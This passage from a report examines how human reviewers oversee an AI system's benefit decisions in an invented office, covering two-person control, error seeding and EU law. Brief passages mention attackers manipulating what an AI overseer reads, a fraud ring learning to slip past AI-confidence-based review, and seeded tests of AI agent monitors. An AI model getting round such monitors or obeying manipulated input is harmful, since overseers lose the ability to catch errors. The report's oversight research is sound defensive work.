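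Large rewards also tempt caseworkers to extort money. A caseworker who earns £1,800 for each reported fraud could threaten to accuse an honest claimant unless he pays her. Tirole rules this out in his basic model by assuming that nobody can forge evidence, but an office that relies on a caseworker's notes of a telephone call cannot make that assumption. Reducing G is safer. If the office paid the £3,000 in 12 instalments and a different caseworker reviewed each one, a single bribe would buy only £250, and a reward of £150 would be enough to outweigh the bribe.

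The AI system makes a bribe easier to hide. If the system's proposal is already wrong in the claimant's favour, a corrupt caseworker only has to approve it. An honest caseworker who catches 44% of wrong decisions misses about 14 in a five-day week, so nobody would notice one more. Seeded errors would not expose the corrupt caseworker either, since she can check those as carefully as anyone.

### Insider threats

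Insider-threat models cover people who misuse access their employer has given them, whether or not they are bribed. One of the oldest is the fraud triangle, which grew out of the criminologist Donald Cressey's interviews with embezzlers in the 1950s. It explains fraud by three factors: a pressure such as debt, an opportunity, and a justification the person accepts. An analyst can use it as a checklist, though many people who are in debt and handle money never steal.

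Other models simulate how an organisation contributes to an attack over time. Gonzalez and Sawicka describe one by Melara and colleagues, in which the man who ran a company's information system attacked the company, called Omega. In the simulation, pressure to grow made managers worry about how this difficult employee disrupted work, and they paid too little attention to the security threat that earlier incidents had revealed. Gonzalez and Sawicka add that companies keep such attacks secret for fear of bad publicity. Modellers can therefore test whether one or two proposed causes are consistent with a case, but cannot say how much each contributed.

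Models that try to identify individual insiders usually flag more innocent people than guilty ones, because few employees are planning misconduct. Suppose ten of a department's 10,000 employees are planning a fraud, and monitoring software flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. It flags nine guilty people and about 100 innocent ones. If managers treat all 109 as suspects, they may create some of the resentment they were trying to detect. If the overseer is an AI system, attackers can also manipulate what it reads so that it approves something harmful.

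### Two-person control

Two-person control is a rule that nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. Banks use it for vaults and large transfers, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons. American military rules require each person to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other, so a second person's presence alone is not enough.

The two-person rule is powerful if the two people are independent. Suppose 2% of caseworkers would take a bribe. If one caseworker can approve a large payment, a claimant who offers a bribe to one at random has a 2% chance of success. If two must approve it and the software assigns both at random, his chance falls to 0.04%. But if the first caseworker can choose a partner from her three colleagues and knows which of them would take a bribe, a corrupt one finds a corrupt partner about 6% of the time, and the claimant's chance triples to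 about 0.12%.

Two-person control can also fail when only one person is corrupt. If the honest partner trusts her colleague, opens only 30% of the files and catches 44% of the errors in those, she stops 13% of bad payments. The other 87% go out with both signatures. A junior partner may also see the problem but not dare to refuse, and a shared password lets one person sign twice.

A series of checks can fail without any malice if several people are careless. In 2007, US Air Force staff mistakenly loaded six missiles with nuclear warheads onto a bomber, which flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. The procedures required several separate verifications, but staff at successive stages failed to make them. Three years earlier, Scott Sagan had argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure, because each guard may leave the work to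 the others and each is another potential insider threat.

Extra people are a particular problem when the aim is to protect information, because any one of them can leak it. If each person with access has a 2% chance of selling claimants' records, the chance that at least one does is 8% with four people and 15% with eight. An office can limit this risk by showing the second checker only the documents the decision depends on.

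Checking every file twice would take the invented office another 25 hours a day, so it could double-check only some of them. If it chose only files where a caseworker overruled the AI system, it would catch a caseworker who invents an award for a friend but miss one who takes money to approve the AI system's mistakes. It would do better to include large payments whether or not the caseworker agreed with the AI system's proposal, and to have the software pick the second checker only after the first has decided.

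## Choosing an oversight design

The invented benefits office can use its estimates to predict how many errors each form of oversight would catch, and at what cost, before it hires anyone or builds a screen. Suppose it is considering three designs. In the single check, one caseworker looks at each proposal. In the double check, two caseworkers do, and either can overturn it. In the selective check, caseworkers look only at the 200 proposals that the AI system is least certain about, and the other 800 go out unread.

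### Three designs compared

The comparison depends on these assumptions, all of them invented:

- The AI system makes 1,000 proposals a day and 20 are wrong. The errors that reach a caseworker are all equally hard to spot.
- In a 90-second check, caseworkers have a sensitivity (d′) of 1.5.
- Under every design, each caseworker overturns 5% of the right proposals they check.
- Nobody rechecks an overturned decision, so overturning a right proposal sends out a wrong decision.
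- A missed error does 13 times as much harm as a wrongly overturned decision. At about this ratio, 5% is the best share to overturn in the single check.
- The selective check takes the same 25 hours as the single check, or seven and a half minutes a file, and the extra time raises sensitivity to 2.5.
- The 200 least certain proposals contain 15 of the 20 errors.

In the last column of the table, a wrongly overturned decision counts as 1 and a missed error as 13.

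| Design | Errors caught, of 20 | Right decisions overturned | Hours a day | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 | 260 |
| Single check | 9 | 49 | 25 | 194 |
| Double check, highly dependent | 11 | 72 | 50 | 185 |
| Double check, independent | 14 | 96 | 50 | 177 |
| Selective check | 12 | 9 | 25 | 112 |

With a single check, a caseworker catches 44% of wrong proposals. The office sends out 60 mistakes, compared with 20 if there were no check. Of the 60, 11 are errors the caseworker missed and 49 are new ones caused by wrong objections. The single check is worth having only because a missed error does much more harm than a wrong objection.

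The number of errors the double check catches depends on how often both caseworkers miss the same one. Each misses 56% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 31% and the pair catches nearly 14 errors. Under THERP's equation for high dependence, the second caseworker misses 78% of the errors that the first has missed, so both miss 43% and the pair catches about 11. The number of right decisions overturned also depends on how much the caseworkers' objections overlap. It is 96 if their objections are independent, 72 under the equation for high dependence, and 49 if both object to exactly the same right decisions.

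The office could get most of this improvement without a second caseworker. If it told its current staff to object more readily, until they overturned 72 right decisions a day, they would catch between 10 and 11 errors. With high dependence, adding the second caseworker would catch less than one extra error a day, for another 25 hours of work. Even with full independence, two caseworkers would catch only about two more errors than a single caseworker who overturns 96 right decisions.

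In the selective check, caseworkers catch 80% of the 15 errors they see, or 12. They miss three and never see the other five. This design does the least harm of any in the table and is the only one that reduces the number of mistakes, from 20 to 17. The independent double check would do less harm only if a missed error were more than about 50 times as bad as a wrong objection.

The selective check's advantage depends on how many errors the 200 files contain and how much the extra time raises caseworkers' sensitivity, and the office has not tested its assumptions about either. If the files contained ten errors instead of 15, caseworkers would catch eight, fewer than with the single check. The files would need to contain at least 11 errors for the selective check to match the single check. If they did contain 15 but the extra time raised sensitivity only to 1.8, caseworkers would again catch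 slightly more with the single check. The office should measure both values before it chooses this design.

The selective check is also the weakest against an opponent. A fraud ring that learned which claims make the AI system confident could get all its claims into the 800 that no caseworker reads. Checking a random 40 of the 800 each day would take five hours and find an ordinary error only about once every four or five days, but the ring would then risk being caught.

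### Evidence on selective checking

A Swedish trial of breast screening supports giving more human attention to cases that a machine scores as high-risk. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report the trial, which randomised more than 105,000 women, in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)*. In one group, an AI system scored each mammogram, two radiologists read those with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women rather than 5.0, did 44% fewer readings, and raised about as many false alarms.

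A radiologist still read every mammogram in that trial, so the result does not show that the office can safely leave 800 files unread. The AI system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the effects of the marks and the sorting cannot be separated.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested the riskier version in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, using an online fact-checking experiment. Participants put in less effort when the AI system was confident. The best policy was to let the AI system decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from automating the confident cases, and showing people the prediction added a negligible amount. A wrong answer in the experiment does far less harm than a missed rent payment, so an office would want to require higher confidence before automating any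 decision.

The office also has to decide what counts as uncertain. Sterz and colleagues describe one method, conformal prediction, in which the AI system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. If the set contains one answer, the decision goes out automatically, and if it contains several, a person chooses among them. For some tasks this has produced more accurate decisions. The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the sets could contain the right answer for 99% of claims overall and still miss it for a tenth of claims from people with lodgers. It also holds only while new cases resemble those the designers used to set it.

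### Measures to make a check more effective

**Judging before seeing the machine's answer.** Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. However, having people decide first does not reliably improve accuracy. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the 70 clinicians scored 85% when the AI system gave its opinion first, 82% when they gave theirs first, and 75% without the system. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance.

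*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022), a study of 19 veterinary radiologists, found a drawback to having people record a provisional answer before they see the AI system's. Radiologists who did so agreed with the system less often, whether or not it was right. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a lower cut-off for disagreeing than better sensitivity to errors. In the invented office, where 98% of proposals are right, most of the extra disagreements would be mistakes. Recording a provisional answer did not slow the radiologists, but a caseworker who has to calculate a full entitlement would need far more than 90 seconds.

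**Forced pauses.** In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to make people think before accepting advice on the ingredients of a meal. Some of the 199 participants had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, some had to make their own decision first, and some saw the advice only if they asked for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

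A 30-second wait on every file would take each caseworker 125 minutes a day, and they have only 45 minutes to spare. Limiting the wait to the 200 files in the selective check would take each caseworker 25 minutes, but it would probably add little because they already have seven and a half minutes to read each of those files.

**Explanations.** *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve the joint accuracy of the person and the AI. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations did not significantly affect how well people and AI performed together.

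*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people, who worked through mazes with a simulated AI system. People overrelied on the AI less when the explanation made its answer easier to verify. This is a reason for the office to show the relevant line of the payslip beside the proposed income, rather than a paragraph on why the proposal is reasonable.

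Explanations may also protect skills. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested explanations that contrast the AI system's choice with the one a person would probably have made. Among 628 participants, these explanations improved the decisions people later made without AI more than ordinary explanations did, without reducing accuracy. This improvement would matter most for caseworkers who have never decided a claim themselves.

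**Written reasons.** Many offices ask for a reason only when someone disagrees with the machine, which makes agreeing easier. In the single check, the four caseworkers object to about 58 proposals a day. If each objection takes two minutes to write, they spend almost two hours a day on them in total, and a caseworker can save time by approving more. Asking for a 20-second reason on every file would remove much of the bias, but it would take five and a half hours a day.

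There is little direct evidence for this measure. The accountability experiments come closest to testing it, and their results differed between students and pilots. A caseworker in a hurry may also paste the same sentence into every file. If the office wants reasons for agreement, it should ask for a fact that the caseworker can get only from the evidence, such as the period the payslip covers. It could perhaps ask for this on only a random tenth of files.

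**Rotation.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention, but they do not test this. The best evidence on a related measure is a British trial of almost 1.2 million women by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016), *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection*. Two people read each batch of mammograms, and in half the batches the second reader read them in reverse order so that the two would not be tired at the same cases. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with the reversed order and 0.87% with the usual one, not a statistically significant difference.

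The trial included enough women to detect even a small benefit. But the typical batch had only 35 cases, and the readers may never have become tired enough for the order to matter. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how a caseworker handles a two-hundredth file. Rotation wastes little time if the office has other useful work, such as answering claimants' calls. The office should test rotation by using it on some days and not others before relying on it.

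**Training about automation bias.** *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half the doctors could consult sound AI advice on six cases, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The second group scored about 14 percentage points lower. The training did not make the doctors immune to automation bias, but it may have reduced it, as the study had no untrained group for comparison.

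### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act relies partly on this kind of awareness. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies
- "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output too much, which the article names as automation bias
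- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The article sets no minimum catch rate, and an overseer who is fully aware of automation bias may still have only 90 seconds. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have their own duty to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. That support arguably includes enough time to do the job.

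Article 14 requires a version of the double check for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the December date would normally apply to the invented office. But if its system is in use before then and the design does not change significantly,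 the office has until 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applies. Organisations previously had to ensure their staff's AI literacy and now have to support it.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Its *Article 22 Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the exceptions as express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. Each requires safeguards, which may include the right to have a person intervene.

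This is a problem for the selective check, because 800 of its decisions each day involve no person. The office would need a law that authorises these decisions, and staff to deal with claimants who ask for a human decision. If claimants asked in 2% of the 800 cases, and each request took seven and a half minutes, that would add two hours of work a day.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 if a person approves it without reading it. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A claimant could make a similar argument about a proposal that a caseworker approved in two seconds. British law is more explicit. *Section 4A Automated individual decision-making* defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it.

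Article 22 could still change, because a separate Omnibus would amend the GDPR. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early draft from member states had dropped a proposal to weaken the article. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

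### Green's critique of oversight policies

Ben Green thinks laws of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without a person, some stressed human discretion, and some required the person's involvement to be meaningful. All relied on people being able to oversee algorithms well, but Green argues that the evidence mostly shows they can't.

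He thinks the larger harm is political, because human review lets an agency defend an algorithm that would otherwise be too flawed to defend. The review reassures the public, so the agency faces less pressure to fix or abandon the algorithm. When something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame, much as in Elish's cases. The Polish job centres fit part of this account, because clerks could change the computer's profiles but rarely did.

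One reply is to keep human oversight but make it conditional on evidence. Green himself proposes this and calls it institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. The agency would bear the burden of proof, whereas now a claimant usually has to show that the human review failed.

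Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful than Green about what human overseers can do. They point to cases in which operators found a machine's errors and to research on the conditions that help, though they describe the evidence as mixed. Mixed evidence is a good reason to test each design, so their view is compatible with Green's remedy. Suppose the invented office had to show that its caseworkers catch at least half the errors and overturn no more than 2% of correct decisions. If the estimates were accurate, the single and double checks would fail and the selective check would pass.

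An evidence requirement has its own weaknesses. The agency may choose its best staff for the test, and a result from March may not apply to the version of the AI system installed in June. An agency could also use a bad result to argue that reviewers add nothing, and then remove them. Green's first step guards against that, because an agency that cannot show its oversight works would also have to justify using the algorithm without it. The office's comparison would therefore also include a design in which caseworkers decide all the claims themselves.

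### Signs that a human check is the wrong safeguard

An office can sometimes tell without an experiment that a human check will not work. The simplest sign is that the operator has too little time, such as 90 seconds for a procedure that takes 115. A check can also fail because the operator cannot stay attentive, even with plenty of time. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander.

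Another sign is that the overseer has no independent information. If a caseworker sees only the AI system's summary of a payslip, she can judge whether the summary is plausible but not whether it is true. A manager can test for this by listing the common errors, noting which document or conversation would reveal each one, and checking whether the caseworker can get to it. If she can't get to anything that would reveal an error, she won't catch it however carefully she works.

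The overseer may also lack the power to stop the decision. Sterz and colleagues call choices that only seem to have an effect "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. Payment software that sends the money before the review ends also makes an objection ineffective. The office can check whether objections work by entering a few on test claims and following them through to payment.

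If any of these signs is present and the office can't remove the cause, it should spend the money elsewhere. Suppose ten of the 20 daily errors come from misread pay periods, and a simple program would catch 90% of those by comparing the period on the payslip with the one in the proposal. The program would stop nine errors a day, as many as the four caseworkers catch in 25 hours.

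## Testing the model and the overseers

The model of the invented benefits office predicts that caseworkers doing a single check will catch 44% of wrong proposals and overturn 5% of right ones. Both figures depend on an assumed sensitivity, so the office has to test them on caseworkers at work. Before testing, it should write down its predictions and the results that would count against them. Otherwise, a manager who sees a catch rate of 30% can easily persuade herself that the model allowed for it.

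The office could start with a rehearsal. Speed and colleagues propose feeding simulated sensor data to a guard's console, so experimenters know which alarms are real. They would record how long each decision takes, what information the guard opens and in what order, and whether the decision is right. The office could do the same with a queue of old claims. But people may check more carefully in a rehearsal than usual, so the office also needs to plant errors in everyday work, as airports do.

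### Threat image projection

Threat image projection (TIP) inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, write that airports usually do this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the screen immediately shows whether the item was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. A message also appears when the screener misses a test image, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

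The usual score is the hit rate, the share of inserted images that the screener detects. EU screeners whose hit rate is too low must take extra training. TIP also makes targets less rare, which should reduce the prevalence effect.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They first asked how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. On average, a screener had to see 125 images in half a year for a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score has consequences for the individual, took 214 images.

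They then compared the scores with almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage. Screeners with better TIP scores also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on TIP had nearly 50% higher odds of finding a covert item, roughly the difference between finding 79% and 85% of them. However, screeners found a smaller share of the covert items than of the TIP images, so TIP scores overstate how much screeners detect.

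One reason is that some test images look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images from their own airport. They judged 34% unrealistic, because the item seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those inserted into bags. Besides inflating the scores, such images could teach screeners to look for signs of a test rather than a bomb.

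Airports can avoid this by preparing images of whole bags in advance and discarding the unrealistic ones. They can then also include harmless test bags to measure false alarms, which Buser and colleagues could not do. But this works only where screeners can't see the real bag.

### Seeding errors in the benefits office

A caseworker sees only a file, so the office can prepare complete test files for fictional claimants. The best errors to plant in them are ones the AI system has actually made. Appeals and audits supply some of these, but only those that somebody noticed, so the office should add others from its list of possible errors. Good seeded errors are hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in research papers to test AI reviewers. The first errors were so basic that the AI models found nearly all of them, and making better ones required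 deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. The office could likewise remove one of three payslips instead of changing a figure.

Someone outside the team should then check whether the files are convincing. In Britain, the defence company QinetiQ reviews airports' test images for the aviation regulator and the transport department, according to its page *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*. The office also needs test files in which the proposal is right, because otherwise a caseworker who recognises a test knows to object.

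A test file must never lead to a payment. The payment software should hold a list of test cases, hidden from caseworkers, and block payment on them whatever the caseworker decides. Giving the fictional claimants no bank account adds a second safeguard. The office also has to arrange for a colleague to answer the telephone as the claimant, or a caseworker who calls will discover the test.

The office should score the final decision, because people who notice an error may not correct it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They expressed disagreement with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI system was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. An office that scored expressed disagreement would have greatly overestimated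 how well its check worked.

The office needs to score false objections separately. It can find them without seeding test cases, by having a senior colleague recheck the 58 or so proposals that caseworkers overturn each day.

Caseworkers should get feedback while they still remember the file. When they miss an error, the office should show them the document that would have revealed it and ask what went wrong. The four conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues suggest possible causes. The caseworker may have lacked the document, the attention, the wish to look or the power to change the decision. Feedback on objections needs careful wording, so that caseworkers who are told "this was not a test" don't take it to mean that the proposal was right. Buser and colleagues warn of a similar mistake among screeners, who may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no test image.

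Finally, test files must stay out of the real records. If they get into the office's statistics, they will distort its error and override rates. If the supplier retrains the AI system on caseworkers' decisions about them, each seeded error that a caseworker approved will train the system to repeat it. The office should keep the test files in a separate record that an auditor can see.

### Programmes and experiments in 2025 and 2026

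Few organisations have published anything like this for overseers of AI. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) studied the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. At these companies, AI monitors watch the AI agents that staff use and pass a few suspicious cases to human reviewers. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors by planting failures in agents' work. They report that nobody has run, or at least publicly shared, a comparable test of the human reviewers.

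Two of the measures they propose are the share of seeded flaws that get past both the monitors and the people, and the share of seeded bad proposals that people override. The first tests the monitors and reviewers together but would reveal little about the reviewers themselves. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them, so few seeded flaws would reach a person. To test the reviewers, the company would also have to plant flaws directly among those 50. At five a week, planting 29 would take about six weeks.

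There are more experiments than programmes. A vendor planted dangerous commands for Anthropic, and Dissanayake and colleagues left silent defects for programmers to find. Both experiments used seeded errors, but their participants were paid testers or volunteers, not overseers doing their usual job.

Public offices also seem to have little guidance or data on how well reviewers correct errors. Guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), titled *Human review*, mentions "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, but only as an option to consider. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the American food assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors an AI system flags. When reviewers rely on those flags alone, 17 jurisdictions reach the target error rate if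 reviewers correct 60% of the errors, and 21 do if they correct all of them. Agencies could use seeded errors to measure the correction rate instead of assuming it.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Suppose caseworkers catch every seeded error in a test. If their true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

An overseer who misses 10% of errors has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching all 29 errors in a test. A perfect score therefore supports a miss rate below 10% at 95% confidence.

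A different formula applies when the office expects some misses and wants to estimate a catch rate c to within a margin E:

n = 1.96² × c × (1 − c) / E²

For a catch rate near 44% and a margin of five percentage points, n is 379.

| What the office wants to establish | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| Miss rate below 10%, with no misses in the test | 29 |
| Miss rate below 10%, with one miss in the test | 46 |
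| Miss rate below 5%, with no misses | 59 |
| Miss rate below 1%, with no misses | 299 |
| Catch rate near 44%, to within 10 points | 95 |
| Catch rate near 44%, to within 5 points | About 380 |

If the office seeds 20 errors a day, checking them takes 30 minutes of the three hours that the four caseworkers share for breaks and calls. The office would reach 380 seeded errors in 19 working days. A separate estimate for each caseworker, with the same margin of error, would take 76 working days.

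The errors also have to be varied. If the office shows the same ten files 38 times each, it will learn a lot about those ten and little about any others. It should include extra examples of any kind of claim that a fraud ring might exploit. If such claims made up a tenth of the 380 errors, the office's estimate for them would rest on only 38 examples and could be wrong by about 16 points.

The rate of false objections is much quicker to measure because correct proposals are so common. One day's 980 correct proposals are enough to estimate a 5% rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

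### What the override rate hides

Many offices already record how often people overrule the machine, and it is tempting to use that figure in place of a test. But very different offices can have the same override rate, as these invented cases show:

| Office | Proposals overturned, of 1,000 | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones caught | Right ones overturned | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
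| Excellent AI system, careful checking | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Usual AI system, almost no checking | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| Poor AI system, vigilant checking | 58 | 60 | 50 | 8 | 18 |
| Usual AI system, needless objections | 58 | 20 | 1 | 57 | 76 |

Real override rates are just as hard to interpret. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes a trial in which judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations 30% of the time, yet made errors at about the same rate as judges without it. The review also covers research in which some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse.

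An average override rate can also hide the fact that reviewers properly check only one kind of decision. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO describes hiring managers who weigh a successful candidate's profile but reject another with one click because of a low automated score. An office should therefore calculate separate override rates for awards and refusals.

In a **blind second review**, another person decides the case without seeing the AI system's proposal or the first person's decision. This can tell apart the two offices that overturn only two proposals. In the careless one, 2% of approved proposals are wrong. If a reliable second reviewer finds no errors in 149 randomly chosen approvals, that supports an error rate below 2% at 95% confidence. To tell apart the two offices that overturn 58, the reviewer only has to look at the overturned proposals.

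Blind reviews can also produce a catch rate for real errors. Suppose a second reviewer decides 1,000 past claims and finds 16 wrong proposals, of which the caseworkers had caught seven. The caseworkers' estimated catch rate is 7/16, or 44%, which is probably too high because errors hard enough for both to miss are never counted. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. At seven and a half minutes a claim, the review would take 125 hours, so seeded errors are a much faster way to get a precise figure. The blind review is mainly useful for checking that figure. If caseworkers catch 80% of seeded errors but only about 40% of real ones, the seeded errors are too easy.

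**Time per case.** A two-second approval is strong evidence that nobody read the payslip, but a modest fall in checking time could be an improvement. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant took over 25% less time to check each legal requirement, and their accuracy rose by about five percentage points. The office should look at how long each document stays open as well as the total time per case.

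**Audited outcomes.** An audit some months later can use evidence that the caseworker never had, such as tax records. The office should audit a random sample of cases rather than rely on appeals, which come mostly from people who received too little. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests a useful model, in which AI companies would record what human review each piece of AI-generated work had, which defects were found later, how serious they were and how long they took to find. If the office kept a similar record, an increase in defects could mean weaker checking or a worse AI system, and the office would still need its seeded errors to tell which.

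The ICO similarly wanted monitoring to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019).

### Side effects of testing

Staff may learn to recognise the tests. Hit rates rose over four years at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, but they could not tell from the data whether screeners had improved or become familiar with the images. They recommend replacing the easiest images as the average hit rate approaches 90%. The office could also give experienced colleagues a mixture of real and test files and ask them to pick out the tests. If they do clearly better than chance, the test files need more work. Pistillo and colleagues warn that seeded tests plausibly overstate real detection, because people behave differently when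 they suspect a test. The office should treat its seeded catch rate as a likely overestimate until blind reviews confirm the rate.

Seeded errors also make the AI system look worse than it is. With 20 seeded errors a day, about 4% of the proposals in the queue are wrong instead of 2%. If caseworkers adjusted fully, and a miss was still 13 times as bad as a false objection, their cut-off would fall from 1.64 to 1.17. They would then catch 63% of wrong proposals but overturn 118 correct ones a day instead of 49. On the scale used to compare the oversight designs, the total harm would rise from 194 to 215. In practice, people seem to adjust only partly.

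Airports welcome this effect because a missed bomb is much worse than an unnecessary bag search. The office might not want it, and could seed five errors a day instead. Even if caseworkers adjusted fully, they would then overturn only 67 correct proposals, but collecting 380 results would take 76 working days. Whichever rate it chooses, the office can't assume that caseworkers will keep catching as many errors after the tests stop.

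The hardest side effect to remove is the pressure that scores put on people. A caseworker who knows that her manager ranks staff by seeded errors caught will object to anything doubtful, or look for signs of a test. Counting false objections in the score deals with the excessive objections, and using realistic files makes tests harder to spot. Rankings are also less informative than they look. If one caseworker catches 44 of 100 seeded errors and another catches 54, two people of equal ability would differ by at least that much about one time in six by chance.

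The office could therefore use the results mainly to judge the screen, the time limit and the AI system, and report them for the team as a whole. It should tell staff that it runs tests, what the software records and who can see it. This does not fully answer the complaint about surveillance, because the software still records each person's work, and a manager with four caseworkers can often guess who missed what. The office would need far more data to justify any penalty than to report a team average, and each harsh use of the scores gives staff another reason to concentrate on the tests instead of the claims.

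### When to re-estimate the model

The clearest reason to repeat the test is a new version of the AI system, even one that makes fewer mistakes. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed 801 untrained people pairs of faces, including pairs of different people that commercial face recognition algorithms had wrongly matched. Reviewers were worse at spotting the false matches that passed stricter security settings. Their success also varied between algorithms of similar accuracy, but this finding is less certain because each algorithm supplied only three false matches at each of the three security levels, so a few unusual faces could have caused the variation.

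In the office, a supplier might likewise remove the obvious errors from a new version and leave the ones that look right to a caseworker. A catch rate measured on last year's errors would then overstate how many of this year's errors caseworkers catch. The office should take its seeded errors from the new version's mistakes.

The estimates can also go out of date when the job changes. The office should test again after it changes the screen, the daily target, the penalties or the mix of claims, or when experienced caseworkers leave. A short test of 95 seeded errors takes five days and would detect a large change.

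Even without any known change, the office should re-estimate if the results fall outside the predicted range, which is 39% to 49% for a catch rate of 44% and 380 seeded errors. The model can also predict the total correctly but be wrong about why caseworkers miss errors. Suppose it attributes most misses to misread payslips, but software records show that caseworkers never opened the payslip in 150 of the 213 cases they missed. The predicted catch rate would be correct, but the office would still waste money on a clearer payslip display.
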